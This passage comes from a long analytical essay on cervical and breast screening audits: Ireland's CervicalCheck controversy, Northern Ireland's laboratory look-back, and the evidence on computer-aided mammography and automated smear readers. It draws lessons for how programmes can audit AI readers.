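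A programme that suspects an AI product of missing cancers could easily end up in the same exchange of letters, since the supplier will usually have a plausible alternative explanation. To settle the matter, the programme needs the ability to run the test itself and a contract that lets it use the results. Quest objected strongly to the release of audit information, and the argument went into the formal dispute procedure under its contract.

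CervicalCheck did not always know who had read a slide. In August 2018 Scally learned that CPL had passed Irish slides to laboratories in San Antonio, Honolulu, Orlando and Victoria, Texas, for at least part of the screening. CPL had stopped working for the programme five years earlier. An auditor has much the same problem without knowing which version of an AI reader scored an image, or at what threshold.

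### Why most of the women were not told

The audit eventually reviewed 1,482 cancers, 1,296 of them in women who had taken part in CervicalCheck. It changed the reading of an earlier smear for 221 women, about one in 5,400 of those the programme had screened. Scally's report gives 209, the count when he was investigating.

The HSE adopted a policy of open disclosure in 2013. CervicalCheck seems to have learned of the policy in 2014, possibly because an employee was still on the mailing list of a hospital where they used to work and received a notice about a training event. Managers decided that the policy should apply to the audit, including past cases, but chose to write to each woman's doctor and leave disclosure to the doctor.

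The first letters went out in February 2016. CervicalCheck generally did not know which hospital was treating a woman's cancer, so it sent about 90% of the letters to colposcopists, many of whom had stopped seeing the patient years before. The letter told them to follow "the local hospital guidelines" if disclosure was indicated, although the policy was national and nobody expected hospitals to write their own. Notes sent with most of the letters allowed doctors to say nothing where they judged that telling the woman would do more harm than good. The colposcopists had not helped design the audit, and most thought that CervicalCheck should speak to the women itself. CervicalCheck's managers met them as a group once, for an hour, in September 2017.

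Scally established what happened to 204 of the women. Doctors told 43 of them or their relatives. They did not tell the other 161, and recorded a reason in only 13 cases. CervicalCheck had no system for checking whether doctors had told them. If a woman had died, its instruction was simply to put the letter in her file.

Vicky Phelan was one of the women with cancer whose doctor had received a letter in 2016. Her court case brought the audit to public attention in April 2018, and the HSE then ordered hospitals to tell everyone at once. The same colposcopists made most of the calls. Some women learned of the audit from the media before anyone contacted them. One consultant told a woman to "watch the news" when she asked how she would hear of future developments.

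Scally accepted that CervicalCheck had wanted women to have the chance to know. He blamed the failure to tell them on a lack of planning, thin staffing and an HSE policy that required disclosure in one paragraph and let doctors opt out a few paragraphs later. He recommended a legal duty of candour, which England already had. CervicalCheck could not manage 207 letters in nearly two years, and one faulty version of AI software could affect many more women at once, in every hospital in the country. Programmes using AI therefore need to decide who will tell women before a fault occurs, and someone has to record that each conversation took place.

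### The cancers the audit did not know about

CervicalCheck could audit only the cancers it knew about. In October 2014 it knew of about 900, while the National Cancer Registry had about 1,200. Some of the gap may have come from different time periods and age groups. Nobody could check this, because the registry would share totals but not individual cases. In 2016 CervicalCheck believed it had data on 79% of the country's cervical cancers.

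CervicalCheck collected its data largely from colposcopy clinics, so the missing fifth of cases was probably not a random sample. The women most likely to be missing were those who had gone to a hospital elsewhere with symptoms, which is how interval cancers usually come to light.

CervicalCheck had been sending its own cases to the registry since 2010, but the registry sent none back until May 2018, when the health minister told it to. The two bodies had drawn up an agreement in 2011, but it ran for only 12 months and the surviving copy has one signature. Registry staff also thought the consent form allowed data to flow in only one direction. Yet the registry exchanged data both ways with BreastCheck, the breast screening programme, and Scally suspected that the order that set up the registry had permitted the transfer all along. He found no sign that anyone formally raised the problem with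 the Department of Health in those eight years.

Under the heading "Missed Opportunities to Ring Alarm Bells", Scally turned to figures that both organisations did have. Effective screening should gradually shift cancers towards earlier stages. Among women of screening age, the share with stage 3 or 4 disease, which has spread beyond the cervix, hardly changed:

| Year | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
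|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 3 or 4 | 33.8% | 24.0% | 26.3% | 23.2% | 31.9% | 27.8% |

Many women of screening age who had cancer had also apparently never been screened. Scally thought these figures should have led someone to look up the women's screening histories. Staff discussed interval cancers in breast screening, sometimes in the same meetings, but he found no sign that they discussed them in cervical screening.

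He did not claim that the figures proved anything, and they could have come from a laboratory that read slides well or one that read them badly. With about 200 cancers a year in this age group, chance can move the late-stage share by about six percentage points in either direction, which covers all the variation in the table. The programme had begun only in 2008, so it had also had little time to affect the figures. Linking individual women's cancer registry and screening records would have been far more useful, because it would have shown which women with cancer had recently had a normal result and from which laboratory. Programmes should have this linkage working before they introduce AI readers, since negotiating it can evidently take most of a decade.

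### A second reading of 1,659 slides

In May 2018 the government commissioned a further review, led by the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists (RCOG) in the UK. It covered women whose cancers were in the registry but had never been audited by CervicalCheck, as well as the 221. According to Ireland's Department of Health's *Minister for Health publishes Report of the Independent Expert Panel Review*, 1,038 women took part, of whom 1,034 had developed cancer. Reports of the findings use both numbers, but 1,034 is the right denominator for the results.

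| Result of the review | Women | Share of 1,034 |
|---|---|---|
| No different reading | 726 | 70% |
| Different reading, no effect on the outcome | 149 | 14% |
| Different reading and a missed opportunity to prevent the cancer or find it earlier | 159 | 15% |

The Irish Times' *CervicalCheck review* reported that 12 of the 159 had died. The panel nevertheless concluded that women could have confidence in the programme, mainly because of a comparison with England, which also re-reads the slides of women who develop cervical cancer. A written answer in the Oireachtas, Ireland's parliament, gives both countries' figures.

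| Original result | Result on review | Ireland | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Negative | 55.1% | 51% |
| Negative | Low grade | Almost 15% | About 20% |
| Negative | High grade | 30% | Just under 20% |
| Low grade | High grade | 66% | 47% |

The first row supports the panel's summary, "in line with England", but given the other rows that summary is generous. When reviewers overturned a negative result, they called the slide high-grade about two-thirds of the time in Ireland and about half the time in England. Even if only a few hundred of the Irish slides were originally negative, the ten-point gap in the third row is too big to be chance. This does not show that the Irish laboratories were worse. The reviewers may have been readier to call a slide high-grade, or the women may have had more advanced changes because many of them were having their first organised screening.

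The cancer statistics gave the panel better evidence that screening was preventing cancer overall. New cases of cervical cancer in Ireland fell by 5.3% a year between 2010 and 2016, after years of increase. The figures are little help in judging any one laboratory, and Henry Kitchener, who led the review, made clear at a hearing in December 2019 that judging the laboratories was not its job (Oireachtas, *Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists Independent Expert Panel Review*, 2019).

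Kitchener also warned the politicians not to read the 30% as the false negative rate of the smear test. Every slide came from a woman who had taken part in a review of cancer cases. In routine screening, if 20 women in 1,000 have abnormal cells and the smear finds 15, then about 985 women get a normal result and 5 of those results (0.5%) are wrong. The same test can have an error rate of 0.5% among all normal results and 45% among the normal results of women who later had cancer.

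### Hindsight bias and control slides

Part of that 45% reflects real abnormalities, because abnormal cells are usually present for years before cervical cancer develops, and women who go on to have cancer are the most likely to have had some on an old slide. The rest comes from hindsight bias. The Irish Times' *CervicalCheck review nears completion but controversy set to continue* pointed out that the reviewers may also have had more time than a screener with a day's work to get through.

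In the RCOG panel's review, screeners at a Scottish hospital laboratory first picked out the slides they thought negative. A consultant read any slide that looked abnormal, and a second consultant read it too if the first one's result differed from CervicalCheck's. If the consultants disagreed, a group decided the result around a microscope with several eyepieces. None of the reviewers knew CervicalCheck's original result. This stops a reviewer from deferring to a colleague or trying to catch one out, but it has no effect on hindsight bias, because they all knew that the women had developed cancer.

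The English audit had the same weakness. The HSE's expert group concluded from published audits that reviewers who know the outcome will change the reading of 30% to 55% of slides. These figures show that Ireland was not unusual, but not how much of the change comes from bias, because nearly all the audits had that bias.

To separate the two, reviewers need control slides from women who stayed well, mixed in so that no one knows which are which. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers who know the outcome change the result for 45 of 100 negative slides from women with cancer. Other reviewers read the same 100 slides mixed with controls, and change the result for 30 of them and for 5 of every 100 controls. Hindsight would then account for about 15 of the original 45 changes, the ordinary tendency of reviewers to overcall for about 5, and abnormalities that a reader could have been expected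 to see for about 25. A real audit could measure these rates.

Kitchener told the hearing that mixing the slides into a laboratory's routine work would have been "impracticable". Reading them would have been manageable. Four controls for every case would have raised the total from 1,659 slides to about 8,300. At the typical 40 slides a day, one screener could have read them all once in about 200 working days. The main obstacle may well have been finding, shipping and disguising the 6,600 extra slides. Even the Coombe, which did mix audit slides into routine work, admitted that staff might notice the numbers were out of sequence.

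Controls would also show when a reviewer is out of practice. *Reviewing historic SurePath slides*, guidance for the English programme, requires reviewers to warn women that staff no longer routinely assess this older type of slide and may miss subtle changes. Digital images make most of this easier, since an auditor can remove the labels from a few thousand mammograms in an afternoon.

### What the families objected to

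The day before Kitchener gave evidence, Lorraine Walsh, one of the 221, told the Oireachtas that only 56% of the roughly 1,850 women invited had taken part (*Engagement with Patient Representatives on CervicalCheck*, 2019). This is a fair objection to treating the results as a verdict on the programme. Women who already suspected a mistake may have been more likely to join, or less likely if they preferred to go to a lawyer, and either would skew the figures.

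She also had a personal reason to distrust the review. On 15 November 2019 she received a report stating that her only slide from before her diagnosis was unavailable. The panel's classification therefore placed her among the women whose results agreed. That evening the HSE rang to say there was a second report. The slide had been found, and the reviewers had read it differently from CervicalCheck.

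Patrick Walker, Kitchener's deputy, told the committee that the panel never classed a missing slide as agreeing or disagreeing, but classed each woman by the slides it did have. This makes sense for a woman with several slides but does not explain what happened to Walsh, who had one. A member of the committee suggested a third category for unknown results, and Walker saw the logic of it. He put the proportion of women concerned at under 2%, so even if all of them had a changed reading, the share of women with changed readings would rise only from 30% to 32%. The distinction is still serious for the women themselves, because being told "agrees" is very different from being told "we could not find your slide". An AI audit will also have missing cases, such as deleted images or scores nobody kept, and should report them separately.

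Walsh also described reports with the wrong dates or cancer stage, which the HSE had to send back. The panel issued three corrected reports, two with new conclusions. After the review, someone put labels back on the wrong slides for three women, two of whom were Walsh and Vicky Phelan. Kitchener called this "a remarkable coincidence" and said it had no effect on the results because the slides had already been read.

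The families' main complaint was about the review's purpose. Stephen Teap, whose wife Irene had died of cervical cancer, wanted to know whether her slides showed the normal limits of screening or a breach of the duty of care. The panel had made clear that its reports were not a judgement on negligence. In *221 calls for independent individual reviews*, the patients' support group 221+ asked for a separate independent review for each woman who wanted one, and Teap asked the government to pay. Without such reviews, families had to go to court, and Cancerworld counted more than 300 cases. Participants should know before they agree to an audit of a whole programme that it cannot settle what a particular reader should have seen on a particular slide.

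### Ireland since 2020

The HSE's expert group, which reported in October 2020, had no international standard to follow. It surveyed screening programmes in 17 countries and regions and found that 11 of them audited interval cancers, only three told women or their doctors the results, and only three calculated an interval cancer rate.

The group proposed separating the two purposes that CervicalCheck had confused. Any woman with invasive cervical cancer can ask for a review of her own case, and she gets the full findings. Her doctor tells her, and must then confirm to CervicalCheck that they have spoken. The programme's own audits, for teaching and quality control, should go ahead only if blinded and anonymous, or if parliament passes a law to keep them confidential. The group also wanted an annual interval cancer rate, like BreastCheck's, based on better data from the registry. CervicalCheck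 and the registry had already signed a memorandum of understanding. Mandatory disclosure of serious incidents, which the government had promised in 2019, became law in 2023.

This arrangement is sensible, but if reviewers in an anonymous audit find an obvious miss, nobody can tell the woman unless she has asked for a review herself. The group accepted this partly because it feared that lawsuits would drive staff away and make the programme unaffordable. It also decided that a changed reading is not by itself a patient safety incident, since reviewers expect to change so many. A different arrangement might be reasonable for an AI reader. If an anonymous audit uncovered a faulty version of the AI, it would also identify a group of living women who could still benefit from another test, so the programme would need a way to recover their names.

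In 2020 CervicalCheck also began testing samples for HPV first. Of every 1,000 women screened, about 20 have precancerous changes, and the HPV test finds about 18 of them. Laboratory staff now examine cells only from women who test positive, about 15% as many as before. The change reduces the number of silent misses, but the old audit figures are no longer a baseline for the new test. In 2023 the International Agency for Research on Cancer published best-practice recommendations covering audit and communication, as a minister told the Oireachtas (2023), which later programmes can use as a starting point.

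### The fall in high-grade results in Northern Ireland

In late 2021, new clinical managers at the Southern Health and Social Care Trust, which runs health services in one part of Northern Ireland, reported that some of its smear screeners might have been underperforming for years. The Trust and the Public Health Agency, which is responsible for quality assurance in screening, commissioned a series of investigations. Atherton (2026) reviewed them all for the health minister in *Summary Report on Issues Related to Northern Ireland Cervical Screening Programme (NICSP)*.

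The first review, by the consulting arm of the Royal College of Pathologists, found that the proportion of smears with high-grade results fell from 1.6% in 2012/13 to 0.51% in 2021/22. It also found that several screeners had missed national standards and worked a lot of overtime, and that those under suspicion had the heaviest workloads. The consultants thought a significant number of women had probably received a false negative result, but could not say how many.

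A laboratory can see a fall like this within months, but the cause may not be obvious. HPV vaccination may explain part of the drop, since the first vaccinated women were reaching screening age during this period. Comparing the laboratory's figures with those of others in Northern Ireland year by year would have helped, because vaccination should have lowered the figures at all of them. A much faster fall at one laboratory would have needed another explanation.

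Quality assurance visits in 2009 and 2014 and a data review in 2015 all raised concerns about either the screeners or the way the laboratory measured their performance. Neither the Trust nor the Agency followed up these concerns properly. Relations between their staff broke down, and the Agency had no specialist quality assurance staff for cervical screening laboratories from 2015 to 2023.

### The look-back on 17,425 women

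The Royal College's consultants did not recommend a look-back, partly because they doubted that UK laboratories had the staff for it. The Trust and the Agency went ahead after Northern Ireland's move to HPV testing freed screeners at other laboratories. The look-back covered 17,425 women who had received a negative result on a slide first read by one of four screeners. Staff re-read the last slide for some women, and others had a new smear. The reviewers agreed with the original reading in 96% of cases and found no missed cancers.

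Atherton and an outside expert both considered the exercise well designed, and its results make it unlikely that large numbers of women came to harm. But the 96% agreement is less reassuring than it sounds, because most slides are normal and easy to agree on. For example, if 20 women in 1,000 have abnormal cells, a good screener might find 15 of them and a poor one only 10. A perfect reviewer would agree with 99.5% of the good screener's normal results and 99.0% of the poor one's, even though the poor screener missed twice as many women. The 4% disagreement in the look-back is much larger than the 0.5% and 1.0% in this example, so most of it probably came from borderline slides and cautious reviewers. It would be more useful to know how many high-grade changes colposcopy then confirmed, and how a matching batch of slides from screeners who were not under suspicion compared, but Atherton's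 summary gives neither.

The absence of missed cancers is also weaker evidence than it appears. Cervical cancer is rare enough that only two or three cases a year would be expected in a group this size, even without allowing for the recent negative smear. The look-back also left out some of the women who had already fallen ill. A separate study of registry data found 12 cancers that would have met the look-back's criteria, all of which had already gone through the routine audit of cancer cases.

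That registry study compared the Southern area with the rest of Northern Ireland and with England from 2009 to 2023. It found no statistical difference in how often women developed cervical cancer, how advanced it was or how many died. In a report published by the Southern Health and Social Care Trust (2025), an outside reviewer agreed that the area's figures gave no cause for concern. Atherton found this only mildly reassuring, since it would take an "egregious" failure to change the overall picture. For example, if an area has 20 cervical cancers a year, it will have 300 over 15 years, and chance can move that total by about 35 either way. Two extra cancers a year would add only 30, so they would go unnoticed.

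A third investigation looked closely at 12 women who had developed cancer and whose earlier tests had failed the routine audit. The Trust treated each case as a serious adverse incident. Reviewers examined 29 slides and seem to have disagreed with the first screener on 14 of the 19 they could compare, though they also disagreed with one another on five. Eight of the 12 cancers were adenocarcinomas, which begin in gland cells and are hard to spot on a smear. The four screeners were not responsible for every miss. In some cases a consultant pathologist wrongly downgraded a slide that a screener had flagged, and in others a negative HPV test on a borderline slide sent the woman back to routine screening. When an AI reader works alongside people, a missed cancer will also follow from a series of decisions, and an audit that records only the final result can attribute the miss to the wrong one.

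### Rapid review or final report

The most awkward question was whether the four screeners had underperformed at all. A screener's sensitivity is the number of abnormal slides she flags divided by the number of abnormal slides the laboratory knows about. The laboratory learns of the ones she missed only if someone else catches them, so her measured sensitivity depends on how thorough the second check is.

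In most UK laboratories, the second look is a rapid review, much briefer than the first screen. The Southern laboratory replaced it with a second full screen. The change was well meant and probably caught more abnormal slides, but it lowered the first screeners' measured sensitivity. Suppose that 100 slides are abnormal and a screener flags 85. If a rapid review catches 5 of the others, her measured sensitivity is 85 out of 90, or 94%. If a second full screen catches 11, and the laboratory measures her against all the abnormal slides in its final reports, her measured sensitivity is 85 out of 96, or 89%. A laboratory that requires 90% would investigate her only in the second case, although her work is the same in both.

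Atherton found that experts disagreed about whether screeners should be compared with the final report or with rapid review. Managers at the Southern laboratory insisted that they had always used the final report. A review by NHS England found that they had done so only until 2018/19, and implied that rapid review was the standard. The Public Health Agency's paper described one method in its text and the other in its table, as did the English guidance. One laboratory in England and one in Scotland told the Trust that they used the final report. The Agency had asked the Royal College's consultants to examine the question, but their report did not cover it.

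The outside expert who assessed the look-back thought that these differences could have made the screeners seem worse than they were. Atherton agreed that this was possible but could not say whether it explained the whole problem. The differences do not explain the fall in the share of smears reported as high-grade, because that share does not depend on a benchmark for sensitivity. A laboratory that screens every slide twice should, if anything, report more abnormalities. The summary notes the fall but does not explain it, although it is the strongest sign of a real decline.

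This problem affects AI readers at least as much, since the measured sensitivity of Google's mammography software also depended on which cancers were counted. If a hospital pairs the software with a more careful human reader, it will find more of the software's misses, and the measured sensitivity will drop even though the software has not changed. Sites can be compared only if they use the same second look and the same definition of which cancers count, and a programme should write both down before the first reading. The Southern laboratory had also set its own "action levels" below the national targets without consulting the Agency, so poor scores did not get the attention they should have. A clinic could cause similar harm by adjusting its AI threshold locally.

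### Whose miss was it?

Women affected by the failures, some of whom belong to a group called Ladies with Letters, have asked for a statutory public inquiry. Atherton advised that an inquiry would be unlikely to add much on the technical questions. When a woman's abnormal cells had been missed, nobody could tell whether a good screener would have found them.

Women in a group like this can learn at most the probability that the decline in sensitivity caused their missed result. If sensitivity fell from 75% to 60%, the screeners would miss 40 of every 100 women with abnormal cells instead of 25. The decline would account for about 15 of those 40 misses, or 37.5%, but none of the women could know whether hers was one of them. This calculation isn't possible for Northern Ireland, because the dispute over yardsticks means that nobody knows either sensitivity. If an AI reader had been set at the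 wrong threshold, the programme could check from each woman's score whether the right threshold would have flagged her, provided that it had kept the scores.

Northern Ireland has since concentrated smear reading in a single laboratory in Belfast. One laboratory should be easier to supervise than several, but Northern Ireland now has no other to compare it with. Atherton therefore recommends using outside reviewers, and officials have approached colleagues in Scotland.

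## Earlier reading machines: computer-aided mammography and automated smear readers

Machines were reading smears and mammograms long before the inquiries in Ireland and Northern Ireland began. Software marked suspicious spots on mammograms, and scanners sorted cervical slides and filed some without a person reading them. Today's AI readers learn from large collections of past images and are much more accurate, so the old figures are a poor guide to how many cancers current products miss. The history is more useful for showing how long it takes to find out whether a tool works. Researchers needed well over a decade to establish that the mammography software was not helping, and by then most American clinics were using it. A British trial tested the smear readers before the NHS had committed to them.

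### How marking software spread through American clinics

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks parts of a mammogram for a radiologist to check. The first system, the ImageChecker, was made by R2 Technology in California, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in June 1998. According to the FDA's announcement (1998), radiologists were to read the films as usual, then switch on the software, look at its marks on a monitor and go back to those spots on the film.

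The manufacturer's studies covered more than 40,000 mammograms and suggested that the software would raise a radiologist's detection rate from about 80% of cancers to almost 88%. This was plausible because the FDA estimated that radiologists had simply overlooked about half of the cancers they missed, and a mark on the screen ought to help them notice those.

But the instructions assume that radiologists do the first reading as carefully as they did before the software arrived. Several early clinical studies relied on the same assumption. A radiologist recorded an opinion without the software, then immediately looked at its marks and recorded another. In that design, the software can help radiologists find more cancers but can hardly make them miss any, because they have already recorded a first opinion. If radiologists in a busy clinic start to rely on the marks and look less closely elsewhere,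 a study of this kind will not detect the change.

American radiologists rarely used CAD until Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people, increased its payment for it in 2002. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that they used it for less than 5% of screening mammograms in 2001 and, by 2008, for 74% of those in the Medicare population. Lehman and colleagues put the cost of CAD at over $400 million a year across all insurers.

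The best evidence in favour of CAD came from Britain, where the question was whether software could replace the second of two readers. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) describes a trial that randomly assigned 31,057 women and found that one reader with CAD detected about as many cancers as two readers without it. The trial compared cancers found at screening, so it did not count those that both arrangements missed. It also did not settle whether CAD helps a radiologist who reads alone, as most in the United States did.

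### What the cancer registries showed

Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, led the first large study of CAD in ordinary American clinics, summarised in the National Institutes of Health news release *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007). His team used data from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, which links mammography records to cancer registries. The data covered 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women, taken between 1998 and 2002 at 43 facilities in three states. Seven of the facilities adopted CAD during that time. The researchers searched the registries for any breast cancer diagnosed within a year of each mammogram. They counted a cancer as caught if the radiologist had asked for further tests, and as missed otherwise.

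At the seven facilities, sensitivity rose from 80.4% before CAD to 84.0% after it. That could easily have been chance, because only 156 of the mammograms read with CAD were from women who had cancer. Recalls and biopsies increased more clearly, with the recall rate rising from 10.1% to 13.2% and biopsies by a fifth. The detection rate barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000. More of the cancers found with CAD were non-invasive, probably because the software was good at marking calcifications.

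The likely explanation is the number of false marks. According to NIH, radiologists had to consider about 2,000 marks on healthy tissue for every cancer the software marked. Radiologists who dismiss that many false marks will probably dismiss some correct ones too.

Fenton repeated the study in 2011 with four more years of data. NEJM Clinician reports that the new study covered 1.6 million mammograms at 90 centres, 25 of which used CAD, and that sensitivity did not change.

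Lehman and colleagues then addressed two remaining objections to the earlier studies, that they relied largely on film mammograms and that the radiologists were still learning to use the software. They linked 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, read by 271 radiologists, to cancer registries. They followed each woman for 12 months or until her next screen, whichever came first. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the results.

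| Study | Mammograms taken | Cancers among women whose mammograms were read with CAD | Sensitivity without CAD | Sensitivity with CAD | Time since approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenton, 2007 | 1998–2002 | 156 | 80.4% | 84.0% | 9 years |
| Fenton, 2011 | 1998–2006 | 1,013 | No change | No change | 13 years |
| Lehman, 2015 | 2003–2009 | 2,520 | 87.3% | 85.3% | 17 years |

The two-point difference in the last row could be due to chance. The rate of cancers that surfaced during follow-up after a normal result was 0.76 per 1,000 with CAD and 0.62 without, a difference that could also be due to chance. After adjustment, the data were compatible with anything from a 13% reduction in these cancers to a 50% increase. Even a study of more than 600,000 mammograms could therefore rule out only a large effect on missed cancers.

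Lehman and colleagues also compared the same radiologists' results with and without CAD. Of the 271 radiologists, 107 had read some mammograms each way, often because they worked at more than one site. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it, a difference that was only just statistically significant. This comparison removes differences in skill between radiologists who chose the software and those who did not.

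This result is uncertain, and Lehman and colleagues themselves advise caution about it. The 107 radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD. At the study's overall rate of about 5 cancers per 1,000, that is around 230 cancers, so the gap amounts to about 15 of them. Radiologists may also have used CAD more often for difficult images. Lehman and colleagues suggest a possible mechanism, based on an earlier experiment in which radiologists were less likely to call a visible lump abnormal if the software had not marked it. If that happens in clinics too, CAD could have helped radiologists catch some cancers they would have overlooked and caused them to overlook others, with a net effect close to zero.

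### Why the clinics could not have noticed

Fenton's first paper appeared almost nine years after the FDA's approval. The mammograms spanned four and a half of those years, follow-up took another year, and linkage, analysis and publication took more than three. Even then, the result for sensitivity was inconclusive. When Lehman and colleagues published, the software had been on the market for 17 years and Medicare had been paying the higher rate for 13.

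No clinic could have worked this out from its own figures. The seven facilities in Fenton's first study each read about 250 mammograms a month with CAD, or 3,000 a year. Five in every 1,000 belonged to women diagnosed with cancer within the year, so each facility had about 15 such women a year. At 80% sensitivity, a facility would miss three of them, compared with about two if the software worked as well as the manufacturer's studies suggested. Fenton and colleagues estimated that a proper test of sensitivity would need about 750,000 mammograms, half of them read with CAD. One of these facilities would have needed more than 120 years to read the CAD half.

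Clinics also had no reliable way to count their misses, since a woman who finds a lump may well go to a different hospital. Their experience with the software was probably encouraging, because staff would remember the occasional cancer it marked that the radiologist had passed over, but they didn't know at the time about cancers that both had missed.

The consortium's records did not originally show which mammograms had been read with CAD. In 2005 registry staff had to ask the facilities when they had installed the software, which brand it was and roughly what share of mammograms they used it for. All seven had the same product and six used it for every mammogram, so these answers were good enough. A programme with several AI products, each with its own updates and thresholds, could not reconstruct its history this way. By 2007 the manufacturer had already updated the ImageChecker, so supporters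 could say that the study applied to an old version. Fenton and colleagues replied that they knew of no study in ordinary clinics in which the newer versions found more cancers, but the burden of proof had clearly fallen on the critics when it belonged with the supporters. In 2015 Fenton wrote a commentary calling for an end to Medicare payments for CAD, which The Hospitalist adapted as *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*.

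### How far the CAD result applies to present AI readers

The finding that CAD did not help should not be applied to current products. Lehman and colleagues calculated that, on the most optimistic view, CAD would find one extra cancer per 1,000 women while producing 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. An AI reader with a 4% threshold flags about 40 women per 1,000, few enough for a radiologist to take each flag seriously. Accuracy also differs. On the old UK mammograms described earlier, Google's software found more of the eventual cancers than the first human reader did.

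AI also differs from CAD in its role. CAD could affect a woman's result only by changing a radiologist's mind, but when AI replaces the second reader, its flag counts as a separate opinion. This makes a correct flag harder to ignore, but leaves one fewer person to catch the cancers the software misses.

The old worry that readers will overlook cancers the software does not mark still applies when a service uses AI as an aid. The risk may be greater with AI, because people have better reasons to trust an accurate system. A study that compares the software alone with a radiologist alone cannot measure how the software influences the reader.

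Almost all of this delay also applies to current AI readers. Better software does not speed up cancer registries or make cancers more common, and a small loss of sensitivity is as hard to see in one clinic's figures now as it was in 2002. The main improvement is that researchers have run large randomised trials of some current AI readers early on, whereas American clinics adopted CAD first and learned how well it worked afterwards.

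### Slides that no one had to read

Automated smear readers went further than CAD because they could remove the human reader entirely for some slides. According to FDA records, the agency approved the AutoPap 300 in September 1995 for quality control, to recheck slides that technicians had already called negative. NeoPath, the manufacturer, then applied to use the machine to identify slides that did not need a human reader. An FDA advisory panel rejected this use in September 1996, and Citeline's *In Brief* reports that the company returned with data from about 31,500 slides. In January 1998 the panel voted 8–0 in favour, with conditions, according to The Gray Sheet's *NeoPath AutoPap Automated Pap Smear Analyzer Recommended for Primary Screening*. The FDA approved the use later that year.

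The machine scanned each slide and ranked it by how likely it was to contain abnormal cells. The FDA's terms, later extended to the liquid-based slides that the NHS uses and reproduced on PubAnnotation, had two parts:

- The machine could class up to 25% of the slides it processed successfully as needing "no further review". The laboratory could report these as negative and file them.
- It had to select at least 15% of the slides for a second reading by a person.

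The second part was the quality check, which tested only the human readers. It was a second manual reading, so slides that the machine had filed without a manual reading were never eligible. Under this rule alone, a laboratory would learn that the machine had filed an abnormal slide only if the woman had a later test or fell ill.

Becton Dickinson later sold the system as FocalPoint. For slides that people still read, it also showed the screener the ten areas most likely to contain abnormal cells, and she screened the whole slide if any looked suspicious. A rival product, the ThinPrep Imaging System, showed 22 areas and did not file any slides without human review.

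### The MAVARIC trial

The NHS commissioned a trial in Greater Manchester to find out whether it should buy either system. The chief investigator was Henry Kitchener, who later led the Irish slide review. *MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) included samples taken from 72,837 women between 2006 and 2009. The trial randomly allocated about a third of the slides to ordinary manual reading alone. The rest were read both manually and with automated assistance, and the worse of the two results decided the woman's care.

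The manual-only group was included partly to blind the screeners. They could not tell whether a slide had already been through the machine, because the staff who did the assisted readings left no ink on the glass and returned the slides to routine work in numerical order. This blinding was better than in most of the Irish audits.

The trial counted women with moderate or severe precancerous changes, or cancer, confirmed by biopsy. Every slide in the paired group was read both ways, so one method could find a lesion within months of the other missing it. Manual reading found 660 of these lesions and assisted reading 608, making assisted reading about 8% less sensitive (relative sensitivity 0.92, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 0.95). For severe changes and cancer alone, it was 5% less sensitive. Screeners could read 60–80% more slides a day with assisted reading, but they found the work more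 monotonous.

Kitchener and colleagues re-examined 61 lesions that only manual reading had caught. In 46 of them, the machine had shown the areas containing the abnormal cells, but the screener had not recognised them. In the other 15, the machine had not shown the right area. Some of the cells were near the edge of the picture, and a screener who sees only ten or 22 small areas loses the context of the whole slide. An audit of the software alone would not have counted three-quarters of these misses as errors, even though switching to the machine caused them.

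MAVARIC's results were a good deal worse than some earlier ones. Kitchener and colleagues list a prospective study of FocalPoint in which assisted reading detected 85.3% of high-grade slides and manual reading only 65.7%. The two studies used different reference standards, with the earlier one relying on expert agreement about the slides and MAVARIC on biopsies. But the comparison probably also depended on how good the human readers were, since a machine can look better than an average laboratory but worse than a careful one.

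### What was in the filed slides

The trial's most favourable finding concerned the slides that the machine marked "no further review". Manual screeners also read these slides, without knowing how the machine had ranked them, so the researchers could check the slides that a laboratory would have filed.

| FocalPoint's ranking | Slides | Moderate or worse lesions found | Lesions per 1,000 slides |
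|---|---|---|---|
| Most suspicious fifth of slides for review | 3,028 | 205 | 68 |
| Second fifth | 3,238 | 41 | 13 |
| Third fifth | 3,270 | 29 | 9 |
| Fourth fifth | 3,303 | 18 | 5 |
| Least suspicious fifth | 3,474 | 18 | 5 |
| No further review | 4,569 | 10 | 2 |

FocalPoint would have filed 22% of the slides, which contained 10 of the 321 known lesions (3.1%). Four of the ten were severe or worse, including one early invasive cancer. Among routine screening samples, the filed slides contained only 2 of 222 known lesions. Kitchener and colleagues recommended against automated reading overall but thought the filing function was very reliable and deserved further consideration.

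That seems fair, but in a large programme a small share is still a lot of women. England screened 3.6 million women in 2008/09. Filing 22% of their slides would have left almost 800,000 unread. At the trial's rate for routine samples, about 420 of those would have come from women with a lesion that a manual reading could find. That rate is based on only two cases, so the true number could be several times higher or lower. Most of these lesions would not have become cancer before the next screen.

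The trial also could count only the disease that somebody found. Of the 4,569 women whose slides FocalPoint would have filed, the programme referred 117 for colposcopy, and 28 of those did not attend. The other 4,452 had no further examination, so any lesions the screeners also missed went uncounted. Suppose the screeners found only half of the lesions in this group because the slides had very few abnormal cells. FocalPoint would then have filed 20 lesions instead of 10. The share would still be modest, but double the published one, and the trial could not have detected the difference.

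Rapid review, which took about 90 seconds a slide in English laboratories, would not have helped much. In the trial, it caught none of the four most serious cases among the filed slides.

### Filing by AI

Many cervical screening programmes, including Ireland's, now test for HPV first, which leaves far fewer slides to read. *Cost‐Effectiveness of Computer‐Assisted Cytology* (Olthof, Kaljouw and colleagues, 2024) modelled computer-assisted reading in this smaller role. Filing slides as normal without human review is less attractive in these programmes, because a far larger share of the remaining slides contains abnormalities.

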